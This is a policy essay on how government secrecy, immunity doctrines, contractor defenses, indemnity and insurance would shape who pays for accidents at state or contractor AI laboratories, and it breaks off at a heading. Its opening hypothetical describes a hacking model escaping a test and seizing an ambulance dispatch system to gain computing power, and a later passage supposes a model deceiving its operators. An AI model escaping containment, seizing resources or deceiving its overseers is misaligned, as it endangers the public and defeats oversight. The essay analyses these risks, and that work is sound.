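Suppose a government laboratory is testing a model that finds and exploits software flaws. The model gets onto the internet through a badly configured connection and, looking for more computing power, takes over a county ambulance service's dispatch system. Two patients die waiting for ambulances. The county's technicians trace the intrusion to a rented server but no further. Months later a newspaper names the laboratory, and the government will neither confirm nor deny the story.

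The families can sue only over human negligence, because a model is not a government employee. The outcome would then depend mostly on who made the mistake and where the harm occurred.

| What happened | Rule that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A technician broke a written rule to disconnect the network | Discretionary-function test | The claim survives |
| The director kept the network connected to save time, and no rule forbade it | Discretionary-function test | The government is immune |
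| The dispatch system was in Canada | Foreign-country exception | The government is immune |
| The dead patients were soldiers hurt on duty | *Feres* | The claim fails |
| The model escaped during an attack on an enemy in wartime | Combatant-activities exception | The government is probably immune |

The families therefore need to prove that the first row is true. The rule is in a classified safety manual, and the evidence that someone broke it is in classified logs. The head of the department claims the privilege. Unlike the widows in *Reynolds*, the families have no unclassified witness to question, so a judge has a stronger reason to read the papers in private. But if the judge decides that the papers contain secrets, the families can't use them as evidence. Their own records prove that someone broke into the dispatch system, but may not prove who did. The newspaper story hardly helps,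 because after *Zubaydah* a court may treat a published fact as secret until an insider confirms it.

An AI accident may be harder to explain without revealing secrets than a plane crash. Vinson believed the widows could show why the B-29's engine caught fire without mentioning the electronics on board. In the ambulance case, the secret equipment caused the deaths, so the families would have to explain what the model could do, how it got out and what was supposed to stop it. A foreign spy would want the same information.

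Hastings-Woodhouse proposes binding safety rules for a government project. These could help such families by leaving officials less discretion, but only if the families were allowed to use the rules in court. Even if they won, little might change at the laboratory, because the act lets a judge award money but not order safer testing, which California wants a court to order at OpenAI.

### Claims that have survived

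The government does not always win these cases. In *Prescott v. United States* (1992), Judge Norris refused to dismiss the claims of 220 people who had worked at the Nevada test site and said radiation had injured them. These workers could try to show that staff had failed to follow the government's plans, whereas the families downwind had challenged the plans themselves. In a case about radioactive contamination of land near the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, an appeals court held that the government and two contractors could be liable, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983).

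The Supreme Court also helped plaintiffs in 2025, when it let a family continue its suit over an FBI raid on its house, which agents had entered by mistake. A lower court had stopped the suit partly because the agents were carrying out federal policy. The justices unanimously rejected that defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States*, but left the lower court to decide how the discretionary-function exception applied.

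The state secrets privilege is also rare. Courts ruled on it in fewer than 100 published civil cases between 1953 and late 2019, according to the law firm Wiley's *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration*. Iraqis who said they had been abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued a contractor, and their case went ahead even though the Pentagon had successfully claimed the privilege three times. A jury found for them in 2024. But a count of published cases leaves out people who never learned what had injured them and people whose lawyers advised them not to sue. Wiley advises contractors that even the possibility of the government claiming the privilege can affect how both sides run a case.

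A laboratory's claims would be more likely to survive if the harm happened on an ordinary network, the victim kept good logs and the government admitted its role. Hugging Face met the first two conditions in July, and OpenAI admitted its role. An agency that expects to win by staying silent has less reason to do so.

### Closed hearings and combat in Britain

British courts once gave the government even more power over evidence. In 1939 the submarine *Thetis* sank during sea trials, killing 99 men, and some of their families sued the builder. The Admiralty refused to release the plans. In *Duncan v. Cammell Laird* (1942), Britain's highest court ruled that courts had to accept a minister's valid objection to releasing evidence. Vinson drew on that case when he wrote *Reynolds*. The British court abandoned the rule in 1968, and British judges can now read the documents and weigh the public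 interest.

Two of the five men in the *Jeppesen* case, Binyam Mohamed and Bisher al-Rawi, also sued the British government, which they accused of complicity in their mistreatment. In 2010 the government settled with them and other former detainees for undisclosed sums. The next year Britain's Supreme Court held that judges could not hear secret evidence behind closed doors in a damages case unless Parliament allowed it, which Parliament did in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

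Under the act, the judge can read the secret evidence and use it to decide the case. The claimants and their lawyers must leave the room. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for them but generally cannot discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. The families in the ambulance case would probably get further under this system than under the American one, because a judge would read the logs and could award damages for what they showed. But the families might lose without learning why, and the public would see only the open part of the judgment.

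British courts also will not judge decisions made in the heat of battle, a doctrine called combat immunity. But in *Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue over poorly protected vehicles and tanks that lacked equipment to identify friendly forces, because officials might have made the relevant choices long before the fighting. *Feres* would have barred an American family from bringing the same claim. Under *Smith*, a careless test at a British laboratory would probably fall outside combat immunity even in wartime. A 2021 law bars most injury claims over military operations abroad after six years, but it would not cover a laboratory in Britain.

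## Suing the contractor when the government shares or pays the bill

Governments get nearly all of their frontier models from private firms, so someone hurt by a military model would usually have a company to sue. Working for the government does not make a company immune. During the Second World War, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied soldiers on an army base. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court repeated that a state can regulate a federal contractor like any other company unless a statute provides otherwise.

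Contractors can still avoid paying. A judge may decide that a lawsuit against a firm really challenges a government decision, in which case the victim gets nothing from the firm. The government may also promise to cover the firm's losses, so the firm loses little even if the victim wins.

### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia Beach but could not get out of the sinking aircraft and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water pressure and had a handle blocked by other equipment. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

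In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a government contractor has a defense against such claims, and sent the case back to check whether the evidence met the defense's conditions. No statute created this defense. Justice Antonin Scalia derived it from the discretionary-function exception, which protects the government when it chooses a military design. He reasoned that suits against the manufacturer would let juries second-guess the same choice, and that manufacturers would raise their prices to cover the risk, making the government pay for a decision that Congress had shielded.

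The manufacturer escapes liability for a design if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two show that an official, and not just the manufacturer, considered the feature that caused the harm. Scalia added the third because a manufacturer might otherwise hide a danger to avoid losing the contract. He also gave examples where the defense fails. If the government orders helicopters from stock by model number, it has no real interest in which way the hatch opens. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can follow both the contract and a state's safety rules.

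Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called the defense "breathtakingly sweeping". He argued that approval could be a rubber stamp from an official who never noticed the flaw, and that the same rule would protect the designer of a government building whose walls fell down. He also objected that contractors had sought this protection from Congress for years without getting it. Scalia usually opposed judge-made law, and *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (Clark, 2017) tries to give the decision a stronger basis by deriving it from the Constitution.

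### A trained model under the three conditions

In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, lawyers at Baker Donelson, expect a great deal of litigation over how this defense applies to AI. They think each of its conditions is harder to meet for a model than for a machine.

Officials usually specify what an AI system should do and let the firm decide how to build it. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement describes the buyer's conduct and doesn't specify a design. The versions of Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil look much like the stock helicopter in Scalia's example, since both companies already sold them to other customers.

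This changes when officials ask for a particular feature. Suppose the military tells a firm to remove the training that makes a model refuse to write attack code, and code from that model later spreads to a hospital. The firm could probably use the defense, because an officer chose the feature. The defense would be harder to use if a model deceived its operators, because no officer can have approved behavior that the firm itself did not expect. The firm would have to show that it had told officials about the risk and that they had accepted it.

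Whether a model conforms to the contract depends on the wording. If the contract forbids the model from ever contacting an outside server, one contact proves a breach. If it requires only that the model pass a test in 99.9% of trials, a model that passes and later contacts a server has arguably conformed. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer contracts written around test scores, and a careless official could sign away a victim's claim by agreeing to one.

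The duty to warn covers only what the firm knows, so a developer that never looks for a danger has nothing to report. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and reports the results is well placed to use the defense. Another appeals court had used a rule that would have suited AI better. If a contractor had a real part in the design, the rule protected it only if it had warned of the risks, told officials about safer designs it reasonably knew of, and received clear permission to go ahead. Scalia rejected the rule because it would discourage firms from helping with designs and leave them exposed to liability unless they found every defect. In a classified program, the warning goes to the officials buying the model, and nobody else has to be told.

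### Claims from the battlefield

Boyle died in a training exercise, but in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009) a federal appeals court in Washington extended Scalia's reasoning to war. Iraqis had sued Titan and CACI, which supplied interpreters and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison. The court ruled that nobody can bring an ordinary injury claim over a firm's work inside combat operations under military command. It relied on the combatant-activities exception, which by its terms protects only the government. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, pointing out that Congress knew how to protect contractors when it wanted to. A second appeals court adopted the rule in 2014.

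That rule reached the Supreme Court after a suicide bombing in Afghanistan. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked at Bagram Airfield for a subcontractor of the engineering firm Fluor. Army rules required Fluor to keep workers like him in constant view outside their work sites. Nayeb built a bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. On Veterans Day 2016, he walked around the base alone for nearly an hour before he blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled against him.

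In April 2026 the Supreme Court revived his case by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the contractor defense applies when the government directed the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. The Army's investigation had concluded that Fluor broke its instructions. Thomas also found nothing in the Constitution that bars every injury claim from a war zone. In 1804 the Court had made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship even though he was following orders, because those orders exceeded the president's legal authority.

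Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government, so state injury law cannot apply on a base under attack. He also predicted that Fluor would blame the Army, which had cleared Nayeb for work despite knowing of his Taliban past. Fluor's lawyers could then demand sensitive documents and question commanders in front of a jury. The decision ended the rule from *Saleh* but left the lower courts to decide whether Fluor was negligent.

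### The same accident at a company

After *Hencely*, a contractor is much easier to sue than the government it works for. The table compares the government laboratory from the earlier example, whose escaped model shut down a county's ambulance dispatch, with a laboratory that a company runs under contract.

| What happened | Government laboratory | Company's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A technician broke a written rule to disconnect the network | The claim survives | The claim survives |
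| The director kept the network connected, and no rule forbade it | The government is immune | The claim probably survives |
| A federal official ordered the connection | The government is probably immune | The company is probably protected |
| The dispatch system was in Canada | The government is immune | The location alone does not block the claim |
| The dead patients were soldiers hurt on duty | The claim fails | Their families can sue, as Hencely did |

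The second row matters most for safety. The gap in the rules protects a government director but leaves a company open to lawsuits, because nobody in government ordered what the company did.

The families would still have to prove what happened. Hencely could quote an Army report that blamed Fluor. A secret AI program might never produce such a report, since officials would have to investigate their own supplier and publish the result. The contract would probably be classified too, so the families could not easily show that the government had never ordered the connection. If the government claimed the state secrets privilege over records that the company needed for its defense, a judge might dismiss the case, as judges dismissed the suit over CIA flights.

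The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a contractor for cheating the government and keep part of the money recovered. Koesters and Lemons expect former employees of AI firms to use it when a firm has overstated a model's accuracy or the degree of human control over it. They think that because such claims are hard to check, the employee will find it easier to dispute what the firm promised and what it delivered. But the Justice Department can take over these suits or ask a judge to dismiss them, and it might do so if a case threatened a program it wanted to protect.

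### The Abu Ghraib verdict

In 2008, three Iraqi men filed a separate suit against CACI, one of the firms in *Saleh*, and it went ahead despite the Pentagon's secrecy claims. The men testified about beatings, sexual abuse and forced nudity at Abu Ghraib. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that the interrogators had carried out the abuse themselves. The first jury deadlocked. In November 2024 a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all.

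By then the men's only remaining claims rested on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict two to one in March 2026, as Just Security reported. In June the Supreme Court ruled in a different case, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, that judges may not use the statute to create claims for modern human rights abuses. The Court still allowed claims only for wrongs corresponding to the few recognized in the eighteenth century, such as piracy.

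The men replied that CACI had behaved like pirates, and the appeals court had called the company a modern-day pirate in March. But the court reversed the verdict on August 28, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). On November 30, the men asked the Supreme Court to restore it, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' announcement, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

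CACI won because the law the men sued under no longer covered their claims, not because of secrecy or its status as a contractor. Before the reversal, Koesters and Lemons thought the case might let foreigners sue AI firms for conspiracy over strikes that the firms' software helped to plan. For now, foreign victims would have to bring ordinary injury claims instead, and an American court might have to apply the law of the country where the strike happened.

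### When the government promises to pay

Indemnification lets people sue the contractor but shifts the cost to the government. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets federal agencies depart from normal contracting rules to help national defense. An agency head can use it to promise that the government will pay a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks".

SamSearch's *FAR 52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2026), a guide to the standard clause, says that the contract has to define those risks and that the promise covers only losses that insurance does not. A second SamSearch guide (2026) says that the agency head can require the firm to carry some financial protection of its own, and that decision is final. The promise can also cover work other than weapons, as in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause I.95* (2020), which puts it into the contract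 for a civilian science laboratory.

To cover an AI firm's liability, an agency would need to describe the danger, such as a hacking model escaping during approved tests. In doing so, it would officially admit that the model was unusually hazardous, though the public might never see the admission.

The main limit on the promise is that the government does not pay if the firm's "principal officials" caused the loss through willful misconduct or bad faith. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) defines them as people who run all or nearly all of the business, a whole plant, or a separate major operation. The government still pays if the loss came from carelessness at any level, or from deliberate rule-breaking by an engineer further down. If a chief executive skipped a containment test to save a week, the firm could lose the cover, but only if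 someone proved willful misconduct or bad faith.

Indemnified firms therefore lose much of their financial reason to be careful, though they can still suffer bad publicity and plaintiffs can still ask for their documents. The agency that has to pay has a reason to inspect the firm's work before an accident, but also to keep quiet after one. The standard clause lets the government direct the firm's defense in court.

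According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the SAFETY Act of 2002 can limit or eliminate a seller's liability when its anti-terrorism technology fails in a terrorist attack, if the Department of Homeland Security has approved the product. The basic approval caps liability at an amount of insurance that the department sets. A higher level of approval also creates a presumption that the contractor defense from *Boyle* applies. An AI system that screens for bombs or spots cyberattacks might qualify. The act would probably not help a firm whose model escaped during a test, because that would not be an act of terrorism.

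There seems to be no public report of a frontier AI developer asking for or receiving either kind of protection. That is weak evidence that none has, because most of the classified contracts are still secret and could contain an indemnity clause.

Developers have sought similar protection from state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the company had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A company could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency study its model, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. Closer ties with the federal government could therefore protect a company from lawsuits by private victims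 in Illinois.

The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and a developer could not argue that its AI had acted on its own. If a state adopted the bill, *Boyle* would probably still override it for features that the federal government had specified, and an indemnity could still pass the cost to taxpayers.

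### The Hanford contractors

During and after the Second World War, DuPont and then General Electric made plutonium for nuclear weapons at Hanford, in Washington State. The work released radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures and got into milk. Local people did not learn how much until 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records. Thousands of residents later sued the two companies, many over thyroid disease.

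In *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008), companies that had made plutonium for the government argued that they were not liable because they had done what it wanted. A federal appeals court rejected this contractor defense. It held that the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government indemnified the companies, already set up a system for nuclear accident claims and left no room for a defense created by judges. The court also upheld a ruling that the companies were strictly liable because making plutonium was abnormally dangerous.

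The plaintiffs gained much less than this suggests. They still had to prove that Hanford's iodine had caused their own illnesses. In a 2005 trial of six test cases, two people won a little over $500,000 between them. The last claims settled in 2015, about 70 years after the largest releases. The government paid the companies' lawyers throughout, so the companies could afford to keep fighting.

A statute sends claims against contractors at the Nevada test site to the government instead. The government can then invoke the discretionary-function exception, which defeated the claims of families living downwind. *Hencely* cites that statute as an example of Congress protecting contractors openly. Congress could give AI contractors the same protection in a similar law.

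### Whether firms need the protection

Scalia thought a manufacturer facing liability for a government design would either refuse the work or charge more. Contractors are already preparing to rethink their risks and prices after *Hencely*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Supporters of indemnity can also argue that it would protect victims. A hacking model that spread through hospitals and banks could cause more damage than its developer is worth. If the government had promised to pay, victims would not have to seek compensation in bankruptcy court.

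That argument supports indemnity better than it supports the contractor defense, which pays victims nothing. Brennan wanted to reinstate the jury award to Boyle's father, and the VFW (2026), a veterans' organization, welcomed *Hencely* as a victory for injured soldiers. Weil, Arnold and Bullock, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call shielding AI firms from injury claims in general a risky bet while nobody knows how large the dangers are or how to prevent them reliably.

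There is little sign so far that AI companies are refusing military work for fear of lawsuits. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies nine days after the Supreme Court decided *Hencely*, although the companies had presumably negotiated most of the terms before the ruling. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on use, and OpenAI signed a classified contract the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. With so many willing suppliers, the government has little need to offer indemnity, though it would have more if only one company could build the model it wanted.

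## Insurers, and what changes when a government carries its own risk

A company without a federal promise to pay its losses can buy insurance, which also moves the cost of an accident to someone else. But an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company's work beforehand, so some scholars regard insurers as private safety regulators. The US government buys almost no insurance, so a laboratory it ran would probably have no insurer to inspect it.

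### The boiler inspectors

In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat crowded with freed Union prisoners of war, exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers visited the factories it insured to look for corroded plates and faulty safety valves. The company spent much of its premium income on these visits, and it could cancel the policy of an owner who ignored the engineers. American mechanical engineers drew on its rules when they wrote a national boiler code, and many states came to accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own. Boiler explosions became much rarer, partly because of better steel and state laws.

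Insurers in other fields charge careful customers less, make cover conditional on precautions, and refuse the worst risks. Some also pay for research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied the government to require airbags.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue generalize from such cases, arguing that insurers often know more about a risk than a public agency does and have more reason to get it right, since they lose money when they misjudge it. Their best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt on the job. Premiums that rise with an employer's injury record seem to have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

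Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this is too optimistic. Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, and they think insurers' discounts and inspections mostly just offset this effect. Suppose a warehouse owner plans to install sprinklers, drops the plan once she has fire insurance, and then installs them after all to get a discount. The discount has only restored a precaution that she would have taken without insurance. To show that insurance reduces harm, its supporters have to compare what insured firms do with what the same firms would have done without insurance.

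*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers can gain by keeping long-term risks in place, because people stop buying cover once a danger is gone.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to determine when each side is right. He expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders. A company loses sales when its product hurts its own customers, but bystanders who don't buy the product can't respond by buying less. He also expects managers to underestimate disasters they have never seen. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

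### What a safety measure is worth to its owner

Suppose an AI laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year. A better containment system would cost $30 million a year and halve the chance of an accident, saving the public an expected $50 million a year. The system is worth buying, but the laboratory's decision depends on who would pay for the accident.

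| Who runs the laboratory | Yearly cost of the risk to them | With the safety measure | Saving | Worth $30 million to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully insured firm | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Uninsured firm worth $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Uninsured firm worth $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Agency whose judgments a central fund pays | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

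The insured firm pays a premium 20% above the expected loss, to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. Halving the risk cuts the premium by $60 million. Without insurance, a firm worth $2 billion can lose only that amount, because bankruptcy would leave the victims to bear the rest. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In this example, the safety measure would pay for itself only if an uninsured firm were worth more than $6 billion.

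The small firm would also have no reason to buy full insurance, because it would pay $120 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Someone, such as a legislature or a large customer, would have to require it to buy the cover.

The first row assumes that the insurer covers the whole loss, can tell that the new system works, and cuts the premium accordingly. If the insurer charged every laboratory the same premium, the insured firm, like the agency, would save nothing.

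The size of the policy matters just as much. If the insurer covered only $300 million, a fair premium with the same 20% margin would be $3.6 million. Halving the risk would then save the firm $1.8 million, so the insurer could hardly persuade it to spend $30 million.

### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Most American business insurers take their standard wording from a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it issued three optional forms that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits a wrong such as libel. The broadest form excludes all three kinds of claim, another excludes only libel and similar claims, and the third excludes injuries and damage caused by a company's products. Their definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can produce text, images, audio,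 video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that use the forms. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company sells the cover customers would then need. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, still didn't know the number in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

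Some insurers have drafted their own AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes claims over almost any use or development of AI from policies covering directors and professional mistakes. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers that get permission may not use it. AIG told Illinois that it had "no plans to implement" its version, according to AI Central's newsletter *The coverage gap*. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described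 exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover:

- **HSB**, the old Hartford boiler company, now part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium businesses in March. One of its own examples is a chatbot's installation guide that causes a flood.
- **QBE** pays fines under the EU's AI Act for customers who can show that they followed the act's governance rules.
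- **Testudo** can price a policy within an hour, Ross (2026) reported. It planned no lengthy audits, and at its launch it would not insure the developers of AI models.
- **Munich Re** covers errors by AI models, for up to $50 million.

QBE's rule comes closest to the boiler inspectors' practice, since a customer has to prove something about its own conduct.

Insurers hesitate partly because thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could bring claims from all of them at once. A boiler insurer could rely on most of its customers not making a claim in a given year, because one exploding boiler does not set off the others in town. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. He is more worried about many linked losses.

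CSIS, a Washington think tank, says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" because they refuse to cover AI risks without saying what precautions would make those risks acceptable. A refusal may make a hospital slower to install a model. But the hospital's insurer has no contract with the company that trained the model, so it has no way to ask for a safer one.

### How frontier developers cover themselves

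Insurance Journal (2025), citing a newspaper's sources, reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through Aon, though one person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. The higher figure is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in one copyright settlement. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims (self-insurance) or creating a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover itself.

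Developers could afford much more insurance than anyone will sell them. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Lewin-Smith said they would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

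Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025, he thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups, while Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi. It therefore looks more like the $100 billion firm in the table than the $2 billion one, and it has a financial reason to buy the containment system even without an insurer.

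That reason works only if managers judge the risk honestly. Trout doubts that they do, because they are racing for market share and tend to be overconfident. An outside insurer would add a second opinion from someone who loses money by being wrong, which a captive can't do because it belongs to the company it insures. Trout therefore wants the law to require a large amount of catastrophe coverage and to stop companies from meeting the requirement with captives alone. He would prefer a single specialist insurer that the developers own together, which could borrow their experts.

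No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer safer. OpenAI did not mention an insurer when it explained its August pause in training. Policy terms are private, so an insurer may have demanded changes that nobody has reported. The closest known example is the testing some specialist insurers do before setting a price, which Hindustan Times calls "a de facto audit". That testing estimates how often a model makes mistakes for its users, and may reveal little about whether an unreleased model could escape a test.

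Developers also buy these policies to reassure regulators and investors, and the reassurance can mislead. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers' guarantees made complex mortgage investments look safer than they were.

Most existing insurance policies probably don't cover military work. Trout says that companies' policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. If a developer's hacking model shut down a foreign power grid on a military mission, the developer's insurers would probably refuse to pay, whether or not the mission was secret. They would therefore have no reason to ask how the developer had tested the model.

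### The Judgment Fund

The federal government can spread losses across all taxpayers, so it usually carries its own risks. Until 1956, Congress had to approve money for most court judgments against the United States. That year it created the Judgment Fund, which permanently authorizes the Treasury to pay judgments and Justice Department settlements when no other money is available for them. The fund has no yearly limit, and Congress does not vote on each payment.

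When the Treasury pays a Tort Claims Act judgment, the agency that caused the harm usually repays nothing. If families won such a case over an accident at a federal AI laboratory, the laboratory's budget would stay the same, and its director could buy the $30 million containment system only by giving up something else. She might still buy it because she is conscientious or fears a scandal, but the lawsuit would give her no financial reason to.

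The fund pays victims promptly, even if the agency has no money to spare, and a large award against a veterans' hospital doesn't force the hospital to treat fewer patients.

Congress has made some exceptions. Since 1978, agencies have had to reimburse the fund when they lose disputes with their contractors, although the law gives them no deadline. Since 2002, they have also had to repay it for awards for job discrimination and for retaliation against whistleblowers. The Postal Service pays its own judgments from its own revenue. No general rule requires an agency to repay the fund for an accident that injures the public.

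### Power reactors and weapons plants

American nuclear law applies two opposite systems to similar dangers. In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and utilities would not build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and added a federal guarantee on top of the private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes this arrangement as a mix of private and public insurance with the government as backstop.

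Congress later replaced most of that guarantee with money from the industry. The owner of a large commercial reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to pay for anything above that. Critics call this cap on the industry's liability a subsidy, since a severe accident could cost far more.

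An owner therefore has reason to worry about other companies' reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up an institute to inspect and rate one another's plants. An insurer owned by the utilities uses those ratings when setting premiums. The utilities also feared public anger and tougher regulation, so sharing the cost of accidents was only part of their motive.

The same act covers the contractors that run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, such as the companies that ran Hanford. They do not need to buy private nuclear insurance or contribute to a shared fund. The Energy Department promises to pay the public's claims, up to a cap of more than $10 billion. This holds even if the contractor's managers caused the accident by willful misconduct, whereas under Public Law 85-804 such misconduct would end the cover.

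Congress responded in 1988 by letting the department fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The law exempted nonprofit operators, including the University of California, which then managed the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. Congress ended the exemption in 2005 but capped a nonprofit's fines each year at the fee it earned that year. The department therefore does much of what insurers do at power plants, but it also sets the production targets that give contractors at weapons plants a reason to neglect safety.

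Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes that Congress treat AI developers like owners of nuclear reactors, making them liable for catastrophes up to a cap, without proof of carelessness, and requiring them to buy insurance. A classified state program would more naturally get the terms weapons contractors have. Insurers' engineers could obtain clearances, but they could not easily show their findings to the other insurers who would have to share the risk.

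### Billing agencies for the danger they create

A government does not have to shield its agencies from the cost of accidents. It can act as its own insurer and send each agency a bill. Several governments do this:

- The US Labor Department charges federal agencies every year for the compensation it pays to their injured workers.
- Australia's federal agencies have paid premiums since 1998 to Comcover, a government insurance fund that also rates how well they manage risk.
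- Hospital trusts in England pay into a shared fund for medical negligence claims. Since 2018 they have been able to earn back part of their maternity payments by meeting a list of safety standards.

The English scheme shows how such a discount can fail. The Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust received almost £1 million after declaring that it met the standards, while investigators were examining deaths of mothers and babies there. It later had to return the money. Trusts had certified their own compliance, which an insurer like Hartford would not have accepted.

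An outside insurer can also discipline a small government. Maywood, California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance, and Lincoln Heights, Ohio, did the same in 2014. Neither town could afford lawsuits without liability insurance. Large American cities usually can, so they often go without it, and a national government never needs it.

A bill based on court judgments would also understate the danger of a secret AI program, because immunity and secrecy stop many victims from winning in court. If only a tenth of the $10 billion in harm led to a payment, the agency's expected bill would be $10 million a year. The containment system would save it $5 million of that, so it still would not spend the $30 million.

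The charge to the agency would have to reflect the full harm, including harm that no court would make the government pay for. Insurers can use past claims to price a hospital's risk because hospitals face thousands of claims a year, but a catastrophic AI accident may never have happened before. Someone with a clearance would have to inspect the laboratory, estimate the risk, and be independent enough to raise the charge when the agency's leaders wanted to move faster. Congress would also have to refuse to increase the agency's budget by the same amount, or the charge would cost the agency nothing. In wartime, Congress might well provide the money.

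## Customers and investors when the state is the buyer

Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe, so they would have to pay for the damage with money from customers and investors. Both groups can withhold that money without going to court. A state laboratory is funded by taxes, so this check can apply to a state program only where the state buys from private firms. In 2026 one such firm, Anthropic, refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes. The government responded by barring defense contractors from using the models in military work.

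### What customers ask for

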